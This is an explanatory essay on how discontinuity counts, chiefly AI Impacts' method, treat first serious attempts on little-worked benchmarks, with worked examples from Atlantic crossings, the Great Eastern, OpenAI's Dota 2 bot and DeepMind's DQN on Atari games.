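# First Serious Attempts on Neglected AI Benchmarks and How Discontinuity Counts Treat Them

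## What a discontinuity count measures and what counts as serious effort

A discontinuity is a sudden technological improvement that would have taken many extra years at the earlier rate of progress. Researchers who want to know whether artificial intelligence (AI) will advance smoothly or in jumps have looked for discontinuities in the histories of ships, bridges, explosives and computer chess, measuring the size of each in years. Their method suits a benchmark (a fixed task with a score) on which many people have long tried to improve. Some famous AI results came instead when a team with money, staff and computers took up a game or test that few people had worked on, and its program soon far outperformed everything before it. Whether such a first serious attempt is a discontinuity, the start of a new trend or neither depends on the counting method and on how hard anyone had tried before.

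In August 2017, OpenAI announced in *Dota 2* (2017) that its program had beaten top professionals in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. There was very little to compare it with. The bots that came with the game did not play one-on-one well, as OpenAI explained in *More on Dota 2* (2017), so the team wrote a scripted bot, which follows fixed rules, partly for comparison. The scripted bot still lost to "reasonable humans". Left alone for ten minutes, it could make 70 last hits, the killing blows that earn a player gold. OpenAI estimated by extrapolation that the trained program could make about 97 out of a possible 101.

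The gain of 27 last hits can't be converted into years of progress, because nobody had a figure for how many last hits a year programs had been gaining before.

### The rule for counting years

A discontinuity count starts from a record series, which lists the best score known at each date on one benchmark. The baseline is the part of the series before the result being judged, and the trend is the line or curve that the baseline seems to follow. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the most developed rule for comparing a new result with its trend. It describes the practice, as of December 2019, of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop.

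The researcher first picks the stretch of the baseline that looks like a single trend. The rate is the average progress over that stretch: the latest earlier score minus the first score in the stretch, divided by the years between them. AI Impacts does not fit a line through all the points. The size of the jump is then

(new score − last score) ÷ rate − years since the last score.

In AI Impacts' example, the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new development reaches 800 units, a gain that would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

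Because the calculation subtracts the elapsed time, a field that stalls and then only catches up with its old trend has no discontinuity. Suppose the record had stood at 600 for a hundred years and then jumped to 800. The gain is still worth 100 years of progress on the old trend, but 100 years have passed, so the size of the discontinuity is zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it represents at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it represents at least a hundred. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated substantially in 2020) lists ten events that passed the hundred-year threshold against a clear trend, mostly in fields far from AI.

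The researcher has to judge whether a trend is linear, with the same number of units gained each year, or exponential, with the same percentage gained each year. AI Impacts leans towards exponential when the data could be either. If two units a year at a level of 600 is treated as growth of a third of one percent a year, the step from 600 to 800 represents about 86 years of progress, and the 95-year discontinuity shrinks to 81. The researcher also has to decide when an old trend has ended. After a single jump AI Impacts keeps the old rate, and it generally starts a new, faster trend only at the third point, after two quick advances in a row. It therefore always measures a lone spectacular result against the old rate, whatever happens afterwards.

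*Description vs simulated prediction*, an essay that grew out of the AI Impacts project, distinguishes how a technology progressed from how well a forecaster of the time would have done by extending the trend. Later data show that steamship crossing times improved linearly, and at that rate they would have needed 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. But to a forecaster looking at the record when the aeroplane arrived, progress might well have seemed exponential, and the forecast would have missed by much less. AI Impacts chose mainly to describe, because description does not require guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought. A discontinuity's size in years therefore describes the shape of a record, and does not directly measure how surprised anyone was or how difficult the achievement was.

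### What a thin baseline does to the number

The rate is in the denominator, so an error in it directly changes the result. Elo ratings, which measure players' strength, make this easy to see. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, with a draw counting as half a win. In the rating tables of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), a 200-point lead predicts a score of about 76% and a 400-point lead about 92%.

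Suppose a new program arrives two years after the last record and is 800 Elo points stronger. The rows below differ only in the earlier trend.

| Earlier trend (Elo points a year) | Years of progress in 800 points | Years elapsed | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 2 | 78 years |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 2 years |

In the first row the program is a substantial discontinuity, and at 7 points a year it would be a large one, of 112 years. In the second row it is hardly a discontinuity. A researcher with thirty years of ratings could easily tell the two trends apart. But when there are only two early programs, written independently a year apart, either rate could arise by chance. The second author might have been a slightly better programmer than the first, or had more free time.

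Weak opponents cause a further difficulty, because Elo measures strength only through results. If the new program wins every game against the old record holder, the games set only a lower limit on the rating gap. FIDE treats the rating difference for a perfect score as indeterminate and lists 800 as a notional figure; any lead above 735 points already rounds to an expected score of 100%. To measure the actual gap, a researcher needs players of intermediate strength. OpenAI had such players for one-on-one Dota 2, but they were successive versions of its own bot, which it rated with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo.

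AI Impacts avoids the worst of this by requiring at least two earlier points. With fewer, there is no trend to compare a result with, so AI Impacts does not consider it a potential discontinuity. The 27 extra last hits don't meet this requirement, because the scripted bot is the only earlier point. AI Impacts also sets a point aside when it suspects that earlier data are missing, or when the value of the score is too ambiguous. Even with two earlier points, the calculation is impossible if both have the same score, because the rate is then zero and can't be used as a divisor.

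An exception applies where a related record limits what the missing rate could have been, though a game that no program has played seriously will seldom have one. AI Impacts had no long series for the world's largest ships, but it had one for the largest British warships. It reports that three years before the steamship Great Eastern, the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the largest of those warships. The overall record could not have been growing much faster than the warship record, so the Great Eastern very probably was a discontinuity.

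The two-point test is a low bar, and AI Impacts also has a researcher judge whether a discontinuity is robust, meaning that it clearly departs from a well-established trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that when a trend is noisy, short, sparse or inconsistent, a departure from the best guess is less surprising, so a jump must be larger to fall clearly outside the range consistent with the trend. Grace made these judgements personally rather than by formula, so two careful people could disagree about a borderline case.

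When a benchmark has a short record, the measured size of a jump can depend heavily on the choice of scale. ImageNet was an annual image-labelling contest first held in 2010, and in its first two years every team mislabelled at least a quarter of the images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate to 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calls the shape of the curve "entirely ambiguous", given only two years of earlier data. The jump equals 3 years of progress at the previous rate when measured on the raw error rate, 4 on its logarithm and 6 on its reciprocal. All three are below the ten-year threshold, so the verdict is the same on each scale, but the largest estimate is twice the smallest.

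Computer chess is the opposite case, because a fifty-year jump there would have been meaningful. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that played programs against each other over thousands of games on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018 the best rating never jumped by ten years or more. A four-year jump in 2008 stands out because the rest of the record is so regular, and new hardware seems to explain part of that jump.

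Few AI benchmarks have a record like that. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing and found that many never came into wide use and that gains tended to come in unforeseen bursts. An AI benchmark chosen arbitrarily will probably have few earlier results to compare a new one against.

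### Prior effort and how to recognise it

Measuring a discontinuity in years treats each year as if it involved a similar amount of work. That is reasonable when about the same number of people work on a problem from decade to decade, but not when a single programmer has worked on it at weekends for five years and a company then assigns a full team. The measure doesn't account for prior effort, meaning the people, money, computing power and years that have already gone into improving a particular score.

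Modern training methods make sharp changes in effort especially visible. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well the action went, and adjusts to collect more reward over the long run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this to a child who learns to ride a bicycle by falling off, without a theory of balance. In self-play, the program's opponents are copies or past versions of itself, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five, the system OpenAI later trained for the full five-against-five game of Dota 2, played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%.

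A team that trains a program by self-play doesn't need strong earlier programs to learn from. The program can go from beginner to professional level within one project, and its intermediate results may never be published. OpenAI's Dota project would appear as a single data point in a record of announced results, although it had its first learning results in a simplified setting on 1 March 2017, barely won its first game against a semi-professional tester on 8 July, and was beating leading professionals by the second week of August.

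Several indicators give an imperfect measure of prior effort. One is team size, which can be roughly judged from a paper's author list. Berner and colleagues' paper on OpenAI Five, for example, lists 25 authors. Computing power is often the clearest indicator. Berner and colleagues report that training lasted ten months, used up to 1,536 graphics processors at once for the learning step, and consumed about 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. These figures describe the new attempt, so measuring prior effort requires the same figures for the previous record holder. A first serious attempt is one whose staff and computing power far exceed those of any earlier recorded attempt.

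Prize money shows whether outsiders had a reason to compete, and the number of entrants shows whether they did. Only prizes for programs are relevant. The 2019 Dota 2 world championship offered more than $35 million to human players, but that money funded no research on Dota programs. A game's age is the weakest sign of serious effort by itself, because a game can be old and popular without anyone trying to write a strong program for it.

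"Nobody had tried" can describe three different levels of effort. With no effort, the only programs are practice opponents supplied by a game's maker or programs a research team writes for comparison, and nobody is competing to raise the score. Hobbyist effort comes from individuals working in their spare time on ordinary computers. It can go on for many years and produce a real series of records, whose slope reflects how much free time people had as well as how hard the task is. Small academic effort comes from a few research groups with students, publications and perhaps a yearly contest. It usually yields the best baseline of the three, with dated and comparable scores, but the rate of improvement is still that of a handful of people on modest budgets.

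It would be convenient to replace calendar years with units of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for something close to this. It calculates the growth rate of research effort as an average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. The inputs are researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI models that help with research. If 60% of a budget goes to researchers, whose number grows by 10% a year, and 40% goes to computing power that doubles each year, effort grows by 46% a year. The formula needs spending figures, which nobody kept for hobbyists. It also doesn't work where effort starts from zero, because percentage growth from zero is undefined.

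Even with good figures on effort, the link between effort and progress would be uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates the returns to research, which on a steady path equal the growth rate of progress divided by the growth rate of effort. For computer chess, the domain with the best data, the estimate is 0.825. For reinforcement learning, with progress taken as the ability to learn from less practice, the 90% interval runs from 0.459 to 3.673, an eightfold range. Nobody can therefore reliably adjust the size of a jump for extra staff and processors. Grace left open whether discontinuities are rarer in trends that receive more effort.

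So a jump's size in years and the effort that preceded it have to be considered together. A first serious attempt is a discontinuity if earlier results had established a trend and the new result is many years ahead of it. It is the first point of a new trend if later results, at a similar level of effort, continue from it at their own rate. It is neither if it falls roughly where the old trend was heading, or if there are too few results before and after it to estimate any rate.

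## How existing counts handle records few people had tried for

AI Impacts applied its rule to 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production and superconductors. It found 88 substantial discontinuities and judged 20 of them robust. Fourteen of the robust ones were also large, meaning worth at least a century of earlier progress. One ship or tower can break records on several measures at once, so the 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 large, robust ones came from ten.

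AI Impacts found at least one substantial discontinuity in 53% of the trends it studied and a large robust one in 32%. It treats such shares as loose upper limits for technology in general, because it went looking for technologies that seemed discontinuous and, in 2015, offered a bounty for suggestions. It followed no formal procedure for choosing cases and describes its selection as probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps.

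The formula produced 88 jumps, of which 20 were robust. For a neglected benchmark, the share that were not robust, more than three-quarters, matters more than either number.

### Columbus's second voyage

The speed of crossing the Atlantic is the clearest example of a record that few people had tried for. The series starts with a crossing in the year 999 at 2.72 knots. Columbus's first voyage, in 1492, averaged 3.29 knots, a gain of little more than half a knot in almost five centuries. His second, a year later, averaged 5.8 knots, a gain of two and a half knots.

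AI Impacts puts the jump from Columbus's voyage at about 1,465 years, assuming exponential progress. Assuming linear progress, the same three speeds give roughly 2,170 years. AI Impacts also counts the voyage three times, because it tracked passengers, military payloads and short messages separately, and in 1493 all three crossed by ship. The voyage therefore accounts for three of the 88 substantial discontinuities and three of the 39 large ones.

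Columbus's voyage accounts for none of the robust discontinuities. The project's public spreadsheet has a column for whether an event looks like a clear and impressive jump relative to an existing trend. All three Columbus entries are marked "no" in that column, with the remarks "trend too short" and "nobody trying". The voyage is still counted in the total but is not on the headline list of ten events.

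Counting the 1492 voyage in the total but not among the robust cases seems right. Nobody was racing across the Atlantic between 999 and 1492, so the tiny rate in the denominator reflects how rarely anyone made the trip much more than how hard it was to build a faster ship. A first serious attempt on an AI benchmark with two weak earlier programs would probably also score a huge number of years and be counted in the total but not among the robust cases.

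AI Impacts did not treat all thin records the same way. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, but AI Impacts thought its own ignorance of earlier gins could easily explain them, and the spreadsheet leaves them out of the 88. The Pyramid of Djoser is one of the ten headline events, with a discontinuity of about 8,500 years, even though only three heights precede it, the last of them 1,350 years older, and a remark beside it reads "old, sparse".

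The size of the jumps may explain the difference. The pyramid was nearly five times as tall as the structure before it, whereas Columbus's second crossing was about 1.8 times as fast as his first. This fits Grace's principle that a jump from a sparse trend has to be bigger to count as robust. But there is no written cut-off between 1.8 and 5 times, where a new AI result could easily fall.

A long period of little progress can greatly inflate the number of years by which a record is ahead of its trend. The Eiffel Tower was about 9,450 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, which starts in 10,000 BC and rises by little more than a centimetre a year. It was 54 years ahead when compared only with structures still standing, because the researchers used a trend from 1874 to 1884 that rose by about two metres a year. They counted the 54-year jump as robust, though they called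 its trend "a bit questionable" because it had only four points. They did not count the 9,450-year jump as robust, remarking "little ongoing progress".

### The missing effort scores

AI Impacts meant to record effort directly. One column in the spreadsheet is a 0-to-5 rating of whether a large spike in effort on the metric caused the jump. Another is a guess, from 1 to 5, at how much effort people were putting into the metric. If the researchers had completed both, anyone could check whether jumps are bigger or more common where few people had been trying.

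The first column appears to be empty for all 88 entries. The second seems to have scores only for the Atlantic crossings, at most 16 entries. There Columbus scores 1 for messages and for military payloads but 3 for passengers, although all three are marked "nobody trying". Both of the first transatlantic telegraph cables score 4. These few scores are guesses about one ocean and aren't obviously consistent with each other, so they can't support a general finding about effort. Answering Grace's question of whether jumps come easily in trends that people don't care about would require new research into each case in the collection.

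### Jumps that came with a surge of spending

A record can count as a discontinuity even if a lot of money was spent on it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from releasing about half as much energy per unit weight as TNT to about twice as much. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much. AI Impacts calls this a discontinuity of roughly 7,000 years and counts it as robust.

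The choice of scale hardly affects that verdict. The 7,000 years assume exponential growth, and a linear trend would give nearly four million. The effect of the money can't be separated from that of the physics. Nuclear fission was a newly discovered source of energy, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to work at all, so a project with the same budget but only chemical explosives would not have produced anything similar.

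The choice of metric matters much more. AI Impacts also looked at explosive power per dollar and found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons were an improvement. A jump achieved with an enormous budget can be smaller on a measure that includes cost. AI benchmark scores seldom account for the developer's budget, so the record includes the full jump even when the team had a thousand times the usual computing power.

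The Great Eastern is a purer case of ambition, since its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, needed no new physics to build a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. Using British warships as a stand-in for the general trend, AI Impacts measures a jump of around 400 years and judges it robust. The ship ran at a loss for years, and by Grace's account nobody built a larger one for about forty years, so this very large investment moved the record without starting a faster trend.

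Even this jump depends on what one takes the earlier trend to be. The size of British warships had been growing at an increasing rate, and a hyperbola, a curve that heads towards infinity at a fixed date, fits it well. On that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. Researchers could at least compare different curves for warships, because the record was long and reflected steady work, but they can't do that with only two hobbyist programs.

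Some jumps happen because the rules of the contest set a threshold. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about 350 years ahead of the trend in passenger speed. A newspaper had offered a large cash prize for the crossing, and several teams were preparing to compete. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but that progress didn't count until they had the range to cross. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean at its top speed. The record similarly omits the gradual progress inside OpenAI's Dota project.

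Of the ten headline events, the altitude record set by the Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris in 1918, is probably the closest to a neglected record. Its shells rose to 42,300 metres, about two and a half times the previous record, for a jump of 227 years. The gun was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and Grace suggests that such a weapon may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. If so, the record jumped because somebody had a new reason to pay for one. The researchers still counted the jump as robust, because the earlier altitude trend looked fairly straight and the gun was far above it. Low effort removes a jump from the headline list only when it also leaves the trend too short or too irregular to judge.

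### Features that nobody was mainly trying to improve

AI Impacts sorted its metrics in a way that comes close to measuring effort. A "feature", such as the size of a ship, is a good property that falls well short of an activity's whole purpose. A "performance proxy", such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day, approximates that purpose. The researchers also separated products, which people use, from technical measures, such as the energy of a particle accelerator.

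| Type of metric | Trends | Substantial discontinuities | Per trend | Large ones per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| All other types | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Product features had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 across the other 22 metrics. One plausible reason is that people work steadily on what they care about most, while a secondary feature advances only when a project happens to need it. For example, a shipping company wants profit, and building larger ships is only one way to get it. If that is right, progress should show more discontinuities on a game that no research group has made a priority than on one where many groups compete every year.

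The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Of the 88 discontinuities in the spreadsheet, 25 come from four overlapping lists of tall structures, and 19 come from two different measures of the same Royal Navy ships. Together these make up half the total. Many of them are also small and not robust. For example, a cathedral in 1569 beat the standing record by two metres and was scored as a 138-year discontinuity. The comparison may reflect how buildings and ships get built more than anything general about neglected metrics.

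In the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a long written debate among AI safety researchers and others, one commenter had gone through about 50 technologies and judged that twelve had plausibly had a big discontinuity. A reply, apparently by Rohin Shah, a participant in the debate, suggested that several of the twelve had jumped because few people had been trying. According to the reply, not many people were working on powered flight before the Wright brothers, hardly anyone was optimising the speed of car production before Ford, and almost nobody had been attempting what the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, made possible.

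Printing was the example with numbers. When the press arrived, Europeans were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year with about 25,000 person-years of labour. According to the reply, nearly all of this labour went into copying books and presumably very little into finding better ways to copy them, so a large industry can have very little research effort behind it.

This explanation is reasonable, but printing is a doubtful example of a jump. Western Europe produced about 17.6 million books in the century to 1500, against 2.75 million in the century before, which the spreadsheet lists as 180 years of progress at once. With one data point per century, being a century or two ahead of the trend is not remarkable, and the centuries ending in 900 and 1200 had jumps of 162 and 135 years without a printing press. The researchers did not count the press as robust. AI Impacts also found that the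 doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, so on these data printing looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single jump.

A discontinuity may often be the first point of a new trend. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, the results that follow a first serious attempt matter as much as the ones before it.

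### The two AI trends in the collection

Only two of the completed case studies are about AI, and neither involves a neglected benchmark. One is computer chess, where the largest jump between 1984 and 2018 was a four-year jump in 2008. In 1951, Alan Turing published a program that could play a full game, so programmers had been working on chess for more than thirty years before the series begins.

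Good records make it possible to estimate what caused the 2008 jump. AI Impacts notes that the Swedish testers moved some programs to faster computers at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 Elo points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the jumps on other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware. Both the faster computers and the new program therefore seem to have contributed. This check is impossible when the new record holder is the only strong program and runs on its developer's own machines.

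The other case is ImageNet, where AlexNet had only two years of earlier contest results to beat and came out at most six years ahead. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate in the first contest, in 2010, as 28.2%, and mentions Pascal VOC, a similar earlier contest. Researchers had therefore brought years of experience with image classification to the first ImageNet entry, which shows that a short series of records doesn't always mean little prior effort.

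The completed studies do not cover Atari games, Dota 2, StarCraft II, poker or Go, so the collection cannot show whether the famous results in those games were discontinuities. Grace herself thought that two AI trends were too few to show whether AI behaves like other technologies.

### Leaving out thin records, or pooling them

Ott and colleagues dealt with short AI records by setting minimum lengths. They mapped a benchmark's progress only if it had results from at least three different dates, and 1,935 of their 3,765 benchmarks (51%) did. They sorted benchmarks by the shape of their progress only if they had at least five successive records over at least a year.

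Benchmarks that pass still lose some information about the first attempt. The first result serves only as an "anchor", a starting line, and improvement counts from the second result onwards. Each improvement is then a share of all the progress from the first result to the last:

(new score − previous score) ÷ (last score − first score).

Suppose a simple baseline scores 10 points, a well-funded team then scores 80, and a later team reaches 90. The well-funded team gets credit for 70 of the 80 points gained, or 88%. Now suppose nobody recorded the baseline and the series runs 80, 85, 90. The 80 becomes the starting point and gets no credit, while the two later steps get half each. If nobody follows up, leaving only the baseline and the 80, the benchmark is left out entirely.

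This is a sensible filter for a study of how the field uses its benchmarks, but it almost inevitably hides first serious attempts. The data also has gaps. Ott and colleagues took their results from Papers With Code, a public repository, and estimated from a sample that it held only about a third of published record-setting results, so some apparent first results must have had predecessors. The measure also doesn't account for time, so a gain that took a month and one that took five years can get the same share.

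Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took almost the opposite approach and combined many short records into one long one. They fitted 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks to a single equation:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so on a benchmark with a slope of 2, a year of typical progress would raise a score from 50% to about 75%.

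The scale partly solves the problem of thin baselines. A new benchmark needs no history of its own, because the models tested on it have usually been tested on other benchmarks too, and those results make it possible to place the new one on the common scale. But Ho and colleagues warn that the difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

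A concentrated effort on one benchmark barely shows up under this method. If a laboratory tuned its model to a neglected test with a slope of 2 and raised its score from 10% to 75%, the gain on that test alone would equal about 1.65 units, or three years of progress. But if the model did no better on ten other tests, its fitted capability would rise only a little, and most of the gain would remain as prediction error on that test. Ho and colleagues also excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks and avoided systems that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark, so their data would not include a program that plays only Dota 2.

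One analysis tested whether attention from laboratories inflates scores by comparing benchmarks from 2024 onwards on which at least one leading developer had publicly reported a result with those on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at 0.55 units a year, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size. The comparison therefore gives little sign that general-purpose models do much worse on neglected benchmarks than on popular ones. But whether a laboratory published a score is a poor measure of how hard it worked to raise it, and a general-purpose model has already had a vast amount of training before it takes any test, including tests its developers have never heard of.

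A pooled scale can still reveal a jump if the improvement spans many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses an index built on the same method and finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. But a researcher who wants to know what happened when one team first made a serious attempt at a single game has to go back to that game's record.

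## Atari games: deep learning against a few academic baselines

The Atari 2600 is a home games console from 1977 with more than 500 games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) made it an AI benchmark with free software that connects a learning program to an emulator of the console. The program receives the screen as an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the game's score. The researchers wanted to test general ability, so they tuned their own programs on five games and then ran them on 50 others without further adjustment.

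Seventeen months later DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, published its first results for a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN). The size of the jump depends on the few programs that came before DQN.

### The programs before DQN

Three of the four people who wrote the Arcade Learning Environment paper worked at the University of Alberta. Provincial and national research grants paid for the work, and Canada's shared academic computing network supplied the processors.

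Their programs were linear learners. A linear learner describes the screen with a long list of yes-or-no features, each with a weight for every action, and estimates an action's value by adding up that action's weights for the features present. It learns the weights from experience, but people design the features. The simplest set divided the screen into 224 tiles and recorded which of 128 colours appeared in each, giving 28,672 features. Other sets added pairs of colours or tried to detect objects. On 40 of 55 games at least one learner beat trivial strategies such as pressing buttons at random or holding the joystick in one position, but no feature set did well on every game.

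Three of the same researchers also published a method called contingency awareness in 2012, which adds features that mark the parts of the screen the player controls. The other main line of work was neuroevolution, which breeds neural networks over many generations and keeps those that score well. Matthew Hausknecht and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin applied a version called HyperNEAT to two Atari games in 2012 and to many more in 2013. Before the shared software existed, a few researchers had tried restricted versions of Pitfall! and Frogger with object detectors. The detector for Pitfall! was written for that game alone.

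A few university researchers had worked on Atari games for two or three years, but no large team had.

### How DQN learns

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the hand-made features with a neural network that learns its own from the pixels. The program shrinks each frame to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four so the network can detect movement. The network's first layers apply small filters across the whole image, so they can recognise a ball or an enemy wherever it appears. The network outputs one number for each joystick action.

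That number, the Q-value, estimates how much reward the program will collect from now on if it takes a given action and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. But it acts at random early in training, and a tenth of the time later on, so that it can discover better moves.

Training compares each estimate with a target:

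target = reward received + γ × highest Q-value on the next screen.

Here γ is a number just below 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose the network's estimate for a move in Breakout is 5, the ball then hits a brick for a reward of 1, and the best action on the next screen has a Q-value of 6. With γ at 0.99, the target is 6.94. The estimate was 1.94 too low, and the training step changes the network's weights to reduce that error.

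The method uses the network's own later estimates to correct its earlier ones, and researchers knew that this could make neural networks unstable. DQN addresses this with experience replay, storing its most recent million frames of play and training on small random samples from them. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so random sampling makes the training data more varied. Replay also lets the program learn from the same experience many times. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched replay off.

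Mnih and colleagues used one design and the same settings for seven games, except that in Space Invaders the program processed every third frame instead of every fourth, because the blinking lasers were invisible when it used every fourth. DQN had a higher average score than the linear learners and contingency awareness on all seven games. It also beat an expert human player on Breakout, Enduro and Pong.

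DeepMind published a larger version in *Nature* in February 2015. Kumaran and Hassabis report that it outscored earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's level on over half of them. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so the ball bounced behind the bricks.

DQN was a first serious attempt mainly because of its staffing. The number of authors had grown from seven to 19, and two of the new ones, Marc Bellemare and Joel Veness, had helped to create the benchmark. The hardware was modest by later standards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which followed the same set-up, gives a run time of about a week per game on one graphics processor. At that rate, one run of all 49 games would take a single processor about a year, a tiny fraction of the computing that OpenAI Five later needed.

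### Scores relative to a human tester

Atari games score on very different scales, so researchers usually convert each result to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human's score − random score).

Normalised scores set random play at 0% and the human tester at 100%. In the *Nature* results for Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN beat random play by 399.5 points and the tester beat it by 30.1, so DQN's normalised score is 399.5 ÷ 30.1, or about 1,327%. The best linear learner scored 5.2 points, which normalises to 12%.

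One very high score, like Breakout's, can dominate an average, so the median is more informative. Across the 49 games, DQN's mean was 241.1% and its median was 93.5%. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) lists scores for linear learners on the same games, and the best of these give a median of about 11%. This comparison favors the linear learners, since it takes the best of four feature sets for each game.

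### Applying the two-point requirement

The rule requires at least two earlier points to set a rate, even when a rise looks as obviously discontinuous as this one, from 11% to 93.5%. The Atari record barely meets this requirement. The linear learners and contingency awareness both date from 2012, which at face value leaves almost no time between them. A researcher could date the linear learners to 2010, when Yavar Naddaf introduced several of the feature sets, although the scores come from the 2012 paper. The rule then gives the following results for the 2013 version of DQN, assuming linear progress and one year between contingency awareness and DQN.

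| Game | Linear learner | Contingency awareness | DQN (2013) | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 404 years |
| Pong | −19 | −17 | 20 | 36 years |
| Seaquest | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 33 years |
| Enduro | 129 | 159 | 470 | 20 years |
| Beam Rider | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 5 years |
| Q*bert | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 5 years |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 268 | 581 | no rate |

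The same method, published on the same day, counts as a large discontinuity in Breakout but falls below the threshold for a substantial one in Beam Rider. The whole baseline trend in Breakout is a gain of 0.8 points. Using an exponential trend reduces the Breakout discontinuity from 404 years to about 46. In Space Invaders, contingency awareness did not set a record, so only one earlier data point remains.

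Space Invaders is fairly typical in this respect. In the scores that Liang and colleagues list, contingency awareness beats the best linear learner on 23 of the 49 games, and the two methods had different amounts of training. On the other 26 games, the earlier record has a single point. DQN therefore fails the two-point requirement on about half the games and meets it on the rest only by relying on a doubtful date, so none of these jumps could count as robust.

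The record also depends on what counts as the same task. Mnih and colleagues compared HyperNEAT's highest-scoring single game with DQN's. On Pong, HyperNEAT scored 19 points to DQN's 21, so hardly any jump remains. On Space Invaders, HyperNEAT led by 1,720 to 1,075. But HyperNEAT got these scores by using a hand-written object detector and replaying a fixed sequence of moves, which would probably fail if the game varied slightly.

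In the original benchmark paper, Bellemare and colleagues also tested planning programs, which could save the game, try out possible futures in the emulator and return to the saved position. One scored 290,700 on Asterix, about 48 times DQN's 2015 score. It took around 15 seconds to choose each action and did not learn anything. It makes sense to keep planning in a separate series, but someone who looked only for the highest Atari score would have found no jump on Asterix.

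### A better linear learner

The low scores before DQN could mean that linear learners were inherently weak or that few people had worked on their features. Liang and three colleagues from Franklin & Marshall College and the University of Alberta tested this by improving the features in three steps.

Their first change was to record the relative positions of two colours instead of their absolute positions. A feature could now represent "a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel", wherever on the screen the pair appeared. With the same amount of training as the original linear learners, this version did better than all four of the older feature sets on 41 of 53 games. In Pong, where the older feature sets had lost almost every point, it won 20 to 15 on average.

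Next they compared the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which gave the program information about movement. Finally they grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs, a crude form of object detection. They called the result Blob-PROST and trained it for 200 million frames, the same number as DQN. They ran it 24 times on each game, whereas DeepMind had reported one run.

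| Measure, over 49 games | Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Games where Blob-PROST's middle run scored higher | 21 | |
| Games where Blob-PROST's best run scored higher | 32 | |
| Games at 75% of the human tester or better | 20 (middle run), 34 (best run) | 29 |
| Median human-normalised score | about 62% (average of runs) | 93.5% |

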